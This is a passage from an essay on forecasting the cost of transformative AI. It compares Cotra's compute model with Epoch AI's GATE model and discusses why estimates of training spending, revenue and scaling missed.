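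The compute requirement is still a guess, so a rerun that gives 2030 doesn't prove that transformative AI will arrive then or that $6 billion will pay for it. Alexander thinks Cotra's average was close to a plausible value, but can't tell whether the method worked or the result was luck.

### What GATE does differently

Cotra's model uses a spending path that she chose in advance, whereas GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, calculates spending by combining a model of AI development with a model of the whole economy. In this combined model, more compute and better methods let AI automate more kinds of work, automation raises output, and investors decide how much of that output to spend on more chips.

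GATE also models automation as gradual, with no single threshold at which AI becomes transformative. Each increase in effective compute automates a further share of tasks, and so has its own value. Suppose a model could automate 1% of the world's paid work. If workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, that work is worth $600 billion a year. A developer that collected a tenth of it would earn $60 billion a year, and investors who want a 15% annual return could justify spending $400 billion to get it.

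GATE estimates how much it is worth investing in AI, rather than what a given capability costs. With its standard settings, the estimate was many times what the industry was spending in 2025. That is hard to score as a forecast, because it describes what investors should do if they believe in large-scale automation, and real investors have doubts. GATE includes some friction by making factories more expensive to build quickly than slowly. But as with Cotra's model, users must supply the relationship between compute and useful work, which is still the least certain part.

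### Why the estimates missed

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the cost of a single training run with the cost of a whole research programme. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about ten times as much on research compute in 2024 as on final training runs, and someone at a leading company could honestly give either figure as the cost of "training". Aschenbrenner avoided the problem by forecasting chips and gigawatts, which outsiders can check using satellite images and permits.

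Alexander assumed that each step in capability needs a fixed multiple of the compute used for the previous step. That had been true of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, because OpenAI improved them mainly by making the pre-training run larger. Reasoning models then gave developers a cheaper way to improve capability. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI could gain more by post-training a smaller model, and that competition left too little time to do the same with one as large as GPT-4.5.

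The saving may have been temporary. The same Epoch AI analysis, from September 2025, predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had learned to scale up post-training. No training compute figure has been published for GPT-6 Astra, so nobody outside OpenAI can check that prediction. Epoch AI also cited a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2025, and the payments to Microsoft alone came to $10.6 billion.

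Larger training runs had also become riskier. Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that a company wants to be sure of its algorithm before it commits to a long run. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Companies put the money into experiments instead, which is one reason total spending kept rising while the cost of final runs stayed well below the forecasts.

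Forecasters also underestimated revenue. Alexander wrote in 2024 that OpenAI couldn't afford a $75 billion model, and that Microsoft or Google could afford one only by spending a large fraction of their resources. Two years later, OpenAI raised $122 billion in one round. He was still right that OpenAI couldn't spend $75 billion on a single training run, but he hadn't expected a startup to have that much money so soon.

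Even people inside the companies found the growth hard to believe. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue was growing tenfold a year and was on track for around $10 billion in 2026. By the end of September, revenue for the year had passed $33 billion. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the full-year total will be about $50 billion, or eleven times 2025 revenue.

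Amodei had refused to plan on that revenue trend, because he would have to commit to buying compute one to two years before he knew what customers would pay. He said in an interview that if he bought $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue came in at $800 billion, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. A forecaster who extended the revenue trend would therefore have overestimated spending on compute. Anthropic has to pay only $70.7 billion of its commitments in the year to September 2027.

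### Is money enough?

All of these estimates assume that a developer with enough money would know how to use it. If the method is wrong, no amount of money will produce the capability. Alexander explains Eliezer Yudkowsky's criticism of Cotra by pointing out that nobody could build a working aeroplane in 1900, whatever the budget. Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of AI, expected a change of method too large for any yearly rate of algorithmic progress to describe. Money has gone into the wrong method before, in projects such as Japan's Fifth Generation.

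The usual reply is that scaling has kept working. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his colleagues first measured the trend when models cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, the size of an academic grant. They predicted that it would continue at $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. Larger runs with more data have kept producing better models over most of the range from $1,000 to Grok 4's estimated $490 million. In February 2026 Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that progress had been as he expected, give or take a year or two. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Alexander's review also finds that the scaling laws have mostly held and that no change of the kind Yudkowsky described has occurred.

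Predictions of particular abilities have been less reliable. A scaling law predicts how accurately a model will predict its data, but a buyer wants to know what work the model can do. Amodei believed in the trend but was still surprised that GPT-3 could write Python. Nobody had set out to teach it to code, and he estimated that only 0.1–1% of its training data was code.

The trend also continued partly because researchers changed the method. In 2024 Alexander expected GPT-6 to need more text than exists, and thought this might be harder to solve with money than a shortage of chips or power. He saw a possible solution in having models generate their own practice material, as they can in chess and mathematics, where a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. But nobody knew how to do this well for ordinary writing. Developers of reasoning models soon used checkable problems on a large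 scale. If developers had only scaled up the 2023 method, $75 billion might have bought much less than Alexander expected.

Defenders of Cotra's approach can accept this, because they argue only that compute is the scarcest input. A developer that can pay $1 billion for a training run can usually also pay for researchers, data and many failed experiments. Yudkowsky himself expected AI to arrive sooner than Cotra did, because he thought that if deep learning stalled, many well-funded people would look for something better.

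The disagreement is therefore mostly about how predictable that search is. Developers of large language models can extrapolate from small training runs before paying for a large one, though they can't be sure which tasks the larger model will be able to do. Goertzel had no comparable measurements for OpenCog. He wrote that he needed an impressive demonstration to attract funding, and funding to build the demonstration.
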